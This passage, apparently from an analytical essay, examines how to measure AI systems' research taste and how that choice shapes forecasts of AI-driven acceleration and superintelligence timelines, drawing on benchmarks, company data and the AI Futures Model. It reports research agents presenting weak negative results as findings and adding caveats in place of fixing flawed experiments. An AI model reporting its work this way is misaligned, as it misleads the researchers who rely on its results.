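But the agents had far more attempts. They tested roughly 150 methods for each flaw, while people contributed about four and could not revise them after seeing the results. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 150 is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four is only 1.0 above it. The agents would therefore win comfortably even if their typical idea were no better than a person's. They also used about 75 hours of processor time on training for each flaw, compared with about six for the human ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result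 as a direct comparison, and it is better evidence for the value of running many small experiments than for the agents' skill at choosing them.

Their other experiment isolates judgment better. They started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, so human guidance on where to begin had no measurable benefit. The agents could drop the human idea after a fair try, and trying dozens of methods may make the starting point matter less.

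The agents also tended to settle on one approach for each flaw. Of their methods for reducing agreement with users, 98% trained the model on its own corrected answers. Of those for reducing power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Both approaches were already dominant in the literature. Two extra runs accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, and they matched or beat the ordinary runs on the benchmarks. In separate audits of the models' behavior, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on agreeing with users.

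All of these agents had a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions that had no score. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit and further credit for processors to find an answer and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

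The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents' first ideas were close to those of the original researchers. They then tested these ideas on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterward. They used less than half of their model credit.

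The agents could often find out what was wrong, because the AI reviewers they consulted raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. Across dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended accepting a paper. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same failures recurred. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But the failures were in designing tests and abandoning bad directions, the skills that the yield form depends on.

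### Measuring taste in units of compute

None of these scores can serve as q in a production function. To measure q, someone has to run the chosen experiments, measure the results on a common scale, and compare the compute used with what a reference researcher would need for the same result. The same programmer should implement everyone's experiments, so that coding skill doesn't affect the comparison.

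*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes close to meeting these conditions. It defines experimental taste as compute efficiency, so a system that reaches an expert's score with half the compute has twice the expert's taste. Its eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The system under test describes experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent, Opus 4.8, always writes and runs the code. A run ends after 40 hours of compute on one Nvidia H100 processor or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

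Jaffe and Sherburn's baseline is the best human attempt on each task, drawn from 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts worked with the same coding agent and budgets. Opus 5.5 matched this baseline with less than half the compute, which gives it a compute multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since then.

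The table lists these multipliers for Anthropic's models alongside their results on the other two tests. The TASTE column gives accuracy on pairs of proposals. The next-step column gives the share of comparisons the model won against researchers at moments when the researchers had taken a detour.

| Model | Released | TASTE | Next step | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 54% | 51% | 0.14 (four tasks) |
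| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 45% | 55% | – |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 49% | 59% | – |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | 64% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 55% | – | 0.84 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 60% | – | – |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 51% | – | 1.12 (four tasks) |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | – | – | 2.30 |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, the compute multiplier rose eightfold on the same four tasks, while accuracy on proposals stayed near chance. One likely reason is that the tasks in TasteVal have a clear and fast measure of success, whereas a model comparing proposals has only its own judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had also never faced the harder version, so their scores might have fallen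 too.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of each run's final solution, regardless of how much compute it had taken. This measure doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration, much more slowly than the multiplier. Over nine months, the two trends imply an eightfold gain in compute efficiency but only about a 50% gain in final results. Both can be true if scores rise slowly late in a run, because a slightly better model then passes the expert's final score much earlier.

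The models also won without original ideas. A model acting as judge checked 540 of their solutions and found no component that was new to the literature, and most of the stronger ones combined known methods. The experts' solutions contained no new components either. The models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from noise. Those experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

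Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring r for AI systems on real outcomes. The best models' errors are now about halfway between the errors from repeating the last score and the minimum that random variation allows. At the current rate, models would close 90% of that gap by about October 2030. Since prediction has improved gradually, most of the recent jump in the multiplier probably came from other skills, such as proposing better candidates or continuing to improve late in a run. About 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved after 30 hours of computing, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

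Opus 5.5 also cost about $280 per run, compared with about $9,100 for an expert, and Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI systems could do much better if they spent as much as people do. But when experiment compute is scarce, a company cannot simply launch thirty runs in place of one, though it can let the system think longer between experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 5 do this, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

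### From a multiplier to a value of q

Even a compute multiplier needs adjusting before a forecaster can use it as q. q is usually measured against a typical researcher, but TasteVal's baseline is the best of about three experts on each task. If the experts' taste varies as much as the AI Futures Model assumes, the best of three is about 1.4 times as good as the typical one. A multiplier of 2.3 would then become a q of about 3.3.

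The forecaster also has to decide how much the saved compute speeds up research. Because each run uses one processor and does one experiment at a time, a multiplier of 2.3 means the system reaches the same result in less than half the computing time. If computing time is all that holds research back, progress is 2.3 times as fast, as in the whole-output form. If the saving counts as 2.3 times as many processors running side by side, research effort in the AI Futures Model rises only 1.4 times. The same measurement could therefore support either version of the yield form.

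TasteVal also covers only part of research taste, because its tasks specify the problem. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose its own goals, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied struggled even when given a question. If AI systems improve more slowly at choosing problems than at designing experiments, the three-month doubling time overstates how fast their overall taste is improving.

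The yield form also assumes that q stays the same when a company's compute changes. Jaffe and Sherburn tested only one compute budget, 40 hours on a single processor, and warn that a different budget could change both the multipliers and their trend. Checking the assumption would require tests that vary both the compute budget and the model.

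## What laboratory data and controlled tests can show

TasteVal and similar benchmarks test AI systems on specially designed tasks. AI companies' budgets offer a different kind of evidence, because each company decides every year how many people to employ and how much compute to buy. Whitfill and Wu used those decisions to estimate how well compute and researchers' labor can substitute for each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

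### What four companies bought

Their method starts from the cost-minimizing condition behind the CES function, which becomes a straight line in logarithms:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

H is the number of staff, K is research compute, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of the line is σ, the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers since 2014, so the estimate of σ depends on how much more compute per employee companies bought in response.

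Few of the numbers come straight from company accounts. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include staff who do no research. Financial statements gave the wages at DeepMind up to 2023 and at OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, but Whitfill and Wu compiled the rest from sources such as job postings and salary websites. For research compute, they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The ratio is hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. A wrong ratio would not change the slope if it were wrong by the same factor every year, but nobody knows whether it was.

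Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. The raw-compute version uses research compute as the input. The experiment-count version uses the ratio of research to training compute as a proxy for the number of near-frontier experiments, so its regression also includes training compute.

| Data | σ, raw compute | σ, experiment count |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
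| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Price of compute recalculated | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to predict pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Standard errors are in parentheses. For the top row they grow to 0.66 and 0.42 when Whitfill and Wu allow for the guesswork in their data. The raw-compute version makes labor and compute strong substitutes. In the experiment-count version they are close to perfect complements, so extra labor without extra experiments would add almost nothing. (A σ below zero is impossible in the model, but these estimates are mostly indistinguishable from zero.)

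Both results come from the same purchases. Processors became cheaper, and companies bought so much more compute that its share of their spending rose, as it would if compute were a substitute for researchers. But training runs grew faster than processors got cheaper, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute even as these experiments became more expensive, as they would if compute and researchers were complements.

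The experiment-count result also depends heavily on how Whitfill and Wu built their data. They set research compute to a third of training compute throughout, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, as they acknowledge. Once the regression accounts for training compute, only headcount can still vary in the ratio K/H. An estimate near zero then means only that headcount hardly moved with the relative wage. Companies that hired as fast as they could find people, whatever the wage, would produce the same estimate.

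Whitfill and Wu do not endorse either version. They have better data for raw compute, but adding training compute to the regression changed σ completely, which should not have happened if the raw compute version were right. They also warn that the data cover only four companies, that much of the variation comes from companies scaling up their training runs, and that wages and compute purchases may influence each other.

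### Where software efficiency drops out

A reader of an early version of the paper pointed out that more efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same processors, so the effective price of compute was falling even faster than rental prices. When Whitfill and Wu assumed that efficiency doubled every eight months and adjusted the price accordingly, the raw-compute σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing below 1. The paper nonetheless describes its estimates with recalculated prices as qualitatively similar to the others. A σ of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, inside Davidson's preferred range. With α = 0.5, the compute ceiling would be about 330 times today's pace. If the estimate of σ were one standard error lower, the ceiling would be about 14 times, and if it were one standard error higher, there would be practically no ceiling.

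This adjustment should make no difference in the experiment-count version, because the efficiency of algorithms, A, cancels out of the ratio of research to training compute. Readers replied that a company could stop making its largest model more capable for a while. Each experiment relevant to that model would then need less compute as algorithms improved, and A would no longer cancel.

The answer changes the conditions for a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that if labor and compute are complements (σ < 1) and better software doesn't increase compute K, an explosion requires φ > 1. They consider this fairly implausible, and in that case even a fixed human staff would set off an explosion. If software efficiency multiplies both the experiments and the AI researchers, the requirement falls to φ + λ > 1, whether or not the inputs are complements.

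### Why better researchers are invisible in the data

Whitfill and Wu treat every employee as equally good, so Davidson's objection to estimates of ρ from other industries applies here too. Another reader added that AI companies have been unable to buy much improvement in the speed or capability of their researchers. A method that infers σ from purchases therefore cannot measure the effect of such improvement.

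If someone had measured researcher quality, q, companies' purchases could in principle reveal where it belongs. Working through the cost-minimizing condition again with q in each position adds a term to the line:

- labor form, F(K, qL): + (1−σ) × ln q
- compute-multiplying form, F(qK, L): − (1−σ) × ln q
- whole-output form, qF(K, L): no extra term

Suppose labor and compute are complements, so 1−σ is positive. In the labor form, better staff work faster and need more compute to stay busy, so the company buys more compute per head. In the compute-multiplying form, they get more from each processor, so the company buys less compute per head. In the whole-output form, both inputs become more productive in the same proportion, so the best mix doesn't change. At σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, all three terms are zero.

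Nobody has measured q at these companies. If it rose while compute got cheaper, because staff gained experience or hiring became more selective, the regression wrongly includes its effect in the estimated response to prices. For example, if q rises by 0.5% for every 1% rise in the relative wage, and an economist who ignores this estimates σ at 0.7, the true value is 0.4 in the labor form, 0.8 in the compute-multiplying form and 0.7 in the whole-output form. With α = 0.5, compute would then limit progress to 1.6, 16 and 5 times today's pace, respectively.

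Researcher quality in the whole-output form can't be detected from what companies buy, so it would show up only in how fast their software improves. Even there, in the equation for the growth of A, a steady rise in q is easy to mistake for a larger θ, or for ideas getting easier to find.

The wage w may be a poor measure of researchers' value to a company. One reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by about 1.5, while doubling its processors would multiply it by only 1.18, although it spends more on processors. In a Cobb-Douglas model with competitive prices, the relative effects of the two inputs determine how spending is split between them, and the reader estimated that the actual split is off by a factor of about nine. These figures are guesses, but if companies cannot hire as many good researchers as they want at the going rate, then w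 is too low and the slope of the line is not σ.

### An old impossibility result

Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez studied a general version of this problem in *Measurement of the Elasticity of Factor Substitution and Bias of Technical Change* (1978). They proved that a time series of inputs, output and prices cannot by itself separate the elasticity of substitution from the direction of technical change (which input the change makes more productive).

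In the CES function Y = F(aK, bL), technical change multiplies compute K by a and labor L by b. Each year, an economist observes output and compute's share of spending. For any ρ other than zero, exactly one pair of a and b reproduces both. Every nonzero ρ therefore fits the data perfectly, but each implies a different history of technical change.

For example, suppose that over some period a company's compute grows tenfold, its staff doubles, its research output grows tenfold, and compute's share of spending rises from 50% to 65%. If ρ = −0.4, labor became about 12 times as productive while each unit of compute became about half as productive, perhaps because experiments had to be bigger. If ρ = +0.4, compute and labor both became about twice as productive. The same data therefore fit both complements with a large improvement in labor and substitutes with a doubling of quality in the whole-output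 form. More years of the same data wouldn't settle which is right, because each year adds two new unknowns, the productivity of labor and of compute, along with two new facts.

The three places where q can enter are three directions of technical change, so this result applies to the choice between the labor form and the yield form. Economists usually get around it by assuming a pattern of technical change, such as steady growth. *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* (Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman, 2010) used simulated data to find conditions under which both the elasticity and the direction can be recovered. This approach suits long national data series better than it suits data from AI companies, which amount to 27 yearly observations and contain no direct measure of research output. Steady growth is also a doubtful assumption for AI researchers, whose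 quality can jump on the day a new model arrives.

### Adding copies, then a better model

An experimenter can separately vary factors that are mixed together in a company's records. She gives identical AI agents a research problem with a measurable result, a set amount of experiment compute and a deadline. She repeats the test, doubling the number of agents each time, until extra agents add almost nothing. Then she replaces every agent with a better model and keeps the compute the same.

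In the labor form, a better model is equivalent to some number of extra copies, so it adds little once extra copies barely raise output. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, a hundred copies produce 1.98 times the output of one, just under the ceiling of 2. Making each of those copies ten times as good raises output by less than 1% in the labor form, but multiplies it by about 9 in the compute-multiplying form and by 10 in the whole-output form.

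If ρ is closer to zero, output keeps rising as copies are added. At ρ = −0.2, going from 1,000 to 2,000 copies still adds about 15%. In that case it is better to compare whole curves, plotting each model's output against the number of copies on logarithmic axes. If the labor form is right, the better model's curve is the old curve shifted left, since each copy does the work of several. If the whole-output form is right, the curve shifts up. If the compute-multiplying form is right, it shifts up and to the right by equal amounts. These shifts look alike where the curve is straight, so the test needs enough copies for the curve to bend.

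A large gain from the better model would still have more than one explanation. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick only the apples below a certain height. Once the robot has quickly cleared the low branches, more robots of the same height are useless, but a taller one would find new apples at once. Cunningham and Shetty write, "You can't get two weeks labor by running an agent twice." In the paper's model, progress depends only on search effort and the agent's reach, not on compute. Even with unlimited processors, extra copies would stop helping and a better model would restart progress.

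Copies can also stop helping because of the limits on dividing work that Trammell describes. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to add compute too after the curve flattens.

| Why extra copies stopped helping | More compute, same model | Better model, same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Too little compute, labor form | Large gain | Almost no gain |
| Too little compute, yield form | Large gain | Large gain |
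| Remaining ideas beyond the model's reach | Almost no gain | Large gain |
| Copies duplicate work or wait for each other | Little gain | Depends on whether the better model coordinates better |

Trammell has proposed part of this design, suggesting that increasingly large populations of agents be given a well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and that their progress be measured over a fixed period. He would also test how many more agents remain useful when they have better coordination tools. This would produce the curve for one model. He notes that copies of one model share biases, so it would be worth adding a group that mixes different models of similar ability, to test whether a lack of variety limits the copies.

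In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill proposed randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each of them discovers. This would show how much compute matters to a given team, but to show where quality enters, the experiment would also have to compare researchers of different quality at each budget. With α = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and one researcher, the labor form predicts that a tenfold rise in quality multiplies output by 2.2 on a tenth of the normal budget and by 3.6 on ten times the normal budget. The compute-multiplying form predicts 3.6 on the smaller budget and 2.2 on the larger one, and the whole-output form predicts 10 on any budget. Ho and Whitfill concede that tests at the scale of the largest models would need the compute of the largest companies.

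### What agents have done so far

Nobody appears to have published the complete test, but several groups have run parts of it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible. METR (2026) considers the speedrun useful for comparing people and agents because it resembles real work on training methods and has a long public record of human contributions.

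In July 2026, METR (2026) reported on six long agent runs that started from the same recent record, each with continuous access to four servers. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, both from 2025, appeared to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it re-ran their final algorithms, so the apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real but modest gains, roughly what a few thousand dollars of human work would have produced. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

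Spending money on compute produced no gains with the older models but some gains with the newer ones. Both the yield form and Cunningham and Shetty's model predict this. METR did not test whether ten copies of GPT-5 would have found something that one missed.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, comes closest to testing the effect of a better model at fixed compute. The AI company ran 18 models on a version of the contest that counts only the number of training steps. Each run had one server with eight Nvidia H200 processors and no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps, and the best result claimed by humans was 2,600. After 24 hours, the best runs had reduced the number of steps to 3,010 for Fable 5, 3,045 for Opus 5, 3,180 for Opus 4.8 and 3,234 for GPT-5.5. Opus 5 therefore cut more than twice as many steps as Opus 4.8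 with the same processors and time.

Two runs of the same model typically ended the first day 54 steps apart, so the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 could be luck. The 135-step difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 is harder to attribute to luck. Prime Intellect usually started three runs per model and continued only the most promising one. The models may also have learned different amounts about the contest in training.

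When Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments instead of equal time, the ranking hardly changed. This is stronger evidence for the yield form, because it shows that the stronger models were not winning just by running more tests. Nearly all the models found the same good ideas, but they differed in how they tested them. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad run or took their own crashes as proof that an idea had failed. Stronger models repeated borderline results and went back to rejected ideas when the recipe changed.

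In 42 runs, agents found that repeating an identical run gives slightly different results, but these results vary much less than results from different random starting points. An agent that knows this can compare two recipes from the same starting point and detect a difference that would otherwise take many more runs to see. This is a direct example of a better researcher learning more from the same compute.

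But the ranking is also consistent with the labor form. A single agent with eight processors may be well short of the point where more labor stops helping, and several copies of Opus 4.8 checking each other's conclusions might have avoided the mistakes that one copy made. Because each run was separate, the results can't show how many copies of a weaker model would match a single stronger one.

In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), agents running on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 used about 14,000 processor-hours in total, and the best of them reached 2,930 steps. Fable 5 later reached 2,726 steps in under nine days on eight processors, which is at most about 1,700 processor-hours. Unlike the older agents, it could not look up the human records. The better model therefore got further on about an eighth of the compute, but the two studies differed in too many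 other ways to estimate q from this comparison.

Changing only the compute is easier. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, gave one agent 16 processors instead of one on a similar problem, and it ran about 90 experiments an hour instead of 10. Each experiment took about five minutes, plus one minute for setup and thought. A single processor was therefore busy for five minutes in every six, so adding agents could have raised the number of experiments it ran by at most a fifth. On a problem like this, an experimenter could run two or three copies of the agent, enough that more copies would add almost no experiments, and then change the model, all for the price of a few days on one processor.

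Such a test would still cover only small experiments. Prime Intellect doubts that methods from its speedrun would necessarily carry over to real training, although the contest did produce Muon, a training method that several companies have since adopted for very large models. Researchers can run a recipe eight times to measure the noise when the model is tiny, but a company's largest training runs are too expensive to repeat. Skill at reading a single noisy result may therefore matter more at that scale than these contests can show.

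## What each choice does to forecasts of acceleration

Until someone runs a test of this kind at scale, forecasters have to assume either that better researchers count as more labor or that they get more from each unit of experiment compute. A simple growth equation shows how much their forecasts depend on this choice.

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, equal to 1 today, and let the amount of compute stay fixed. With time units chosen so that today's growth rate is 1, software improves at the rate

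growth rate of A = A^(−β) × Y

where Y is research output and β, as before, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland illustrates the effect of β with an extreme case. AI researchers that would speed up today's work a millionfold would make very little progress if software were already close to the limits of efficiency.

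AI researchers run on the software they improve, so their quality q rises with A. This can be written as q = A^m, so each doubling of A multiplies quality by 2^m.

In the whole-output version of the yield form, with K = L = 1, output equals q and software grows at the rate A^(m−β). This rate rises as software improves when m > β. That is the condition for a taste-only singularity, in which better judgment keeps progress accelerating without extra compute or coding labor.

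In the labor form, a 1% rise in A still raises quality by m percent, but it raises output by only m × s percent, where s is the labor share. Growth accelerates only while m × s is greater than β. When ρ is negative, s falls toward zero as quality rises, so any acceleration has to end.

### A worked case

Suppose m = 3β, α = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and K = L = 1. The labor share starts at one half, so m × s is 1.5β and growth accelerates at first in both forms. In the labor form, growth stops accelerating when the labor share falls to one third. This happens when q^(−0.2) = 0.5, so effective labor, qL, is 32.

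Output is then 0.75^(−5), or 4.2, times its starting level, and improvements are 32^(1/3), or 3.2, times as hard to find. The growth rate peaks here at 4.2/3.2, or about 1.3 times its starting level. At the same level of software, the growth rate under the whole-output form is 32/3.2, or about 10 times its starting level.

| Researcher quality q | Output, labor form | Growth rate, labor form | Growth rate, whole-output form |
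|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.29 | 4.6 |
| 32 | 4.2 | 1.33 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 1.04 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 23.6 | 0.24 | 10,000 |

In the labor form, growth returns to its starting rate when researcher quality reaches about 1,360 times today's level. After that, software improves more slowly than it does today.

In the whole-output form, each doubling of quality takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the previous one, or 63% as long when m = 3β. If the first doubling took a year, all the later ones combined would take about 20 months.

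The forms disagree most sharply when m lies between β and 2β. Growth then accelerates under the whole-output form but slows from the start under the labor form. With larger m, the growth rate under the labor form peaks at only 1.9 times the starting rate at m = 4β and 6.3 times at m = 10β. The peak also depends on ρ. With m = 3β, it is 1.15 times the starting rate at ρ = −0.4 and 1.8 times at ρ = −0.1. At ρ = 0 there is no peak, and growth under the labor form accelerates indefinitely if m is greater than 2β.

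The compute-multiplying form, F(qK, L), gives the same figures as the labor form here because the weights and starting inputs are equal. If AI copies also made labor plentiful, output would approach a ceiling proportional to q, and the condition for acceleration would again be that m exceeds β.

The worked case leaves out those extra copies. If their number rises in proportion to A, effective labor in the labor form grows as A^(m+1) instead of A^m. The early acceleration is then stronger and lasts longer, but the labor share still falls to zero.

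Reducing the compute each experiment needs would change the labor form's forecast much more. If better software raised the compute ceiling in proportion to A, as Davidson argues it could, growth in the labor form would accelerate for any β below 1 once labor was plentiful.

The case also assumes no upper limit on taste. If q stopped rising at some best possible level of judgment, growth would slow in the whole-output form too, because improvements would keep getting harder to find.

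### The AI Futures Model's forecasts

The AI Futures Model multiplies experiment throughput by taste, so it uses the whole-output form for taste. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that, with Lifland's median parameters, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving, so there is no taste-only singularity. The post calculates this as 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), which is the formula above with β = 0.315 and m = 0.248.

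But the parameters are very uncertain. In 38% of Lifland's simulations, the doublings get faster. In 17%, they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027's takeoff forecast, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. That ratio corresponds to an m of about twice β. With that m and α = 0.5, the labor form would give almost no acceleration. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute most of the change since AI 2027 to a lower estimate of how quickly AI systems improve at research taste.

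The 38% figure depends on where taste enters the model. Lifland told AXRP that better taste is "like a multiplier on your experiment compute", and that fivefold better taste gives five times the value per unit of compute, or five times the research effort. These two effects differ in the model because experiment compute has an exponent of about 0.65.

If taste multiplied experiment compute, a taste-only singularity with unlimited coding labor would need m to exceed 0.315/0.65, or about 0.48, instead of 0.315. If taste multiplied coding labor, no value of m could sustain a singularity. Even a temporary acceleration would require an m of about 1.7 (with the α of 0.63 used earlier), seven times Lifland's median.

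### From automated coder to superintelligence

The model's main forecast of acceleration is the time from an automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading project's entire coding staff, to a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. With Lifland's parameters, the gap is under a year in 26% of simulations and under three years in 43%. Kwa puts the median simulation at five years.

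Many of the simulations without a taste-only singularity still reach superintelligence quickly, because the model also includes growing compute and some further gains from coding. A reader found that changing a setting meant to affect only when the automated coder arrives also lengthened the time between that arrival and superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the modelers said this was mostly because the company's compute is growing more slowly when the automated coder arrives later. He delayed the coder's arrival to around 2040 in several ways, and superintelligence followed roughly four years later each time.

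Kokotajlo is unsure this is right. He suspects a later start could mean a much faster takeoff, because so much compute would have accumulated by then. With a median m below β, progress in the model slows without outside growth in compute, and it would depend on that growth even more if the model used the labor form for taste.

In his own forecast, Lifland raises the model's chance of a gap under one year to 30% and of a gap under three years to 60%. He does so partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which could supply more compute. Research may also shift toward work that needs less compute. He expects unknown mistakes in the model to point toward a slower takeoff, but gives the other considerations more weight.

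Lifland's overall median is two years, and Kokotajlo's is a year and a half. Lifland told AXRP that his 80th percentile is ten years or perhaps more. Moving the median from five years to two by judgment is a large correction, so the published forecasts are weaker evidence about the production function than their precision suggests.

Kokotajlo wrote that he trusts the model's forecast of takeoff speed less than its forecast of when takeoff will start. He also thinks that, for now, disputes about how to model takeoff matter more than evidence about individual parameters. He wants to examine whether steps that must happen in sequence, rather than experiment compute, would hold back a company with abundant AI labor.

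### How fast AI taste improves

According to Kwa's summary of the model's sensitivity analysis, the time from automated coder to superintelligence is very sensitive to one parameter, the rate at which AI systems climb the human scale of taste as effective compute grows. Several others could also stretch that time beyond six and a half years, including the gap between median and top researchers, the effect of having a tenth of the experiment compute, and the pace of research with unlimited coding labor. Lifland told AXRP that the rate of improvement in AI taste "essentially hasn't been studied at all, publicly at least".

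Jaffe and Sherburn's compute multipliers allow a rough estimate of m. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four- to fivefold a year in training compute and about threefold in algorithmic efficiency. Together, these double effective compute about 3.7 times a year. The 14-month doubling time that held until December 2025 therefore implies an m of about 0.23, close to Lifland's median. The three-month doubling time since then implies an m of about 1.1, more than three times his median β.

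The steadier trend in the quality of the models' final solutions implies an m of about 0.22. Estimates of m from the same benchmark therefore fall well above or well below the threshold, depending on the measure.

The higher figure probably overstates m for taste as a whole. It comes from less than a year of data on tasks with a clear score. It also falls to roughly 0.4, barely above β, if saved compute counts only as extra processors running side by side. Effective compute may also be growing faster than in the older estimates, which would lower m further.

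### Revisions in 2026

The forecasters now expect the acceleration to start sooner. According to *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, partly because of a switch to METR's newer set of time-horizon measurements. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines again and somewhat more confidence, because the modeling and the evidence had improved.

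These medians are sensitive to an assumption unrelated to quality or compute. In the METR research note on his simpler model, Kwa writes that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He calls this more sensitivity than he would endorse.

### Why a taste-only singularity might be possible

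Kokotajlo argues in *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* that accelerating taste is plausible. The very best researchers in a field seem to have perhaps ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, depending on the field, even though the two groups have nearly the same brain size, years of experience and genes. He reasons that if such small differences have such large effects, minds that differ from ours by more than people differ from one another could have far better taste.

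He imagines the range of possible minds within a factor of 1,000 of a top researcher's brain in size, experience and other respects. Evolution has explored only a tiny part of that range. As in AI 2027, he doubts that the best humans are near a limit, and he would be surprised if the best research taste in that range were only ten times theirs. He suggests that a researcher with enough taste might need no new experiments and could infer the next design from existing results.

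The singularity follows if an AI system's research taste takes less time to double the second time than the first. Kokotajlo adds that AI research could accelerate even if taste alone did not improve that quickly, because gains in speed, coordination, coding and the number of copies would also contribute.

The argument is better evidence that taste has room to grow than that it would grow quickly. A long acceleration requires a high limit on q, but the growth condition compares m with β, and the size of the range of possible minds determines neither. The small differences between people are relevant to m because they suggest that a small change can greatly improve taste. But it took billions of people for those changes to appear, and nobody knows how much training compute or algorithmic progress an equivalent change would take in an AI system.

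The AI Futures Model later assumed a smaller gap than tenfold. In that model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has about 2.2 times the research taste of one at the 90th, although company researchers are a more select group than a whole field.

A reply to the post restated the argument in terms of labor. It treated better algorithms as an increase in the labor that AI researchers supply, and better taste as another way to get useful work out of the same processors. Doubling algorithmic efficiency might then be equivalent to a 2.5-fold increase in labor (an exponent of 1.3) instead of a twofold one. The writer also thought that developers could train AI systems to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, which would be very hard for people, and use the predictions to choose which experiments to run.

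Counting better research taste as more labor makes the argument for acceleration much weaker if compute limits research. With β = 0.315, α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, raising the exponent from 1 to 1.3 raises the peak growth rate from 1.4 to 2.0 times its starting value. Growth slows after that peak, however much taste improves. Kokotajlo's own version, in which better taste reduces the number of experiments needed for a given advance, has no peak.

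### Measuring the feedback without choosing a form

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the choice by combining human researchers, AI labor and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort, and asking how much it rises when AI systems become more capable. They call acceleration self-sustaining if algorithms improve faster as they get better, even with human labor and compute fixed. This happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

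The first number is the return to research, which is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. Another number is how much capabilities rise with algorithmic efficiency. Capability is measured here by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, or about 6.5 points per unit increase in the natural log of efficiency.

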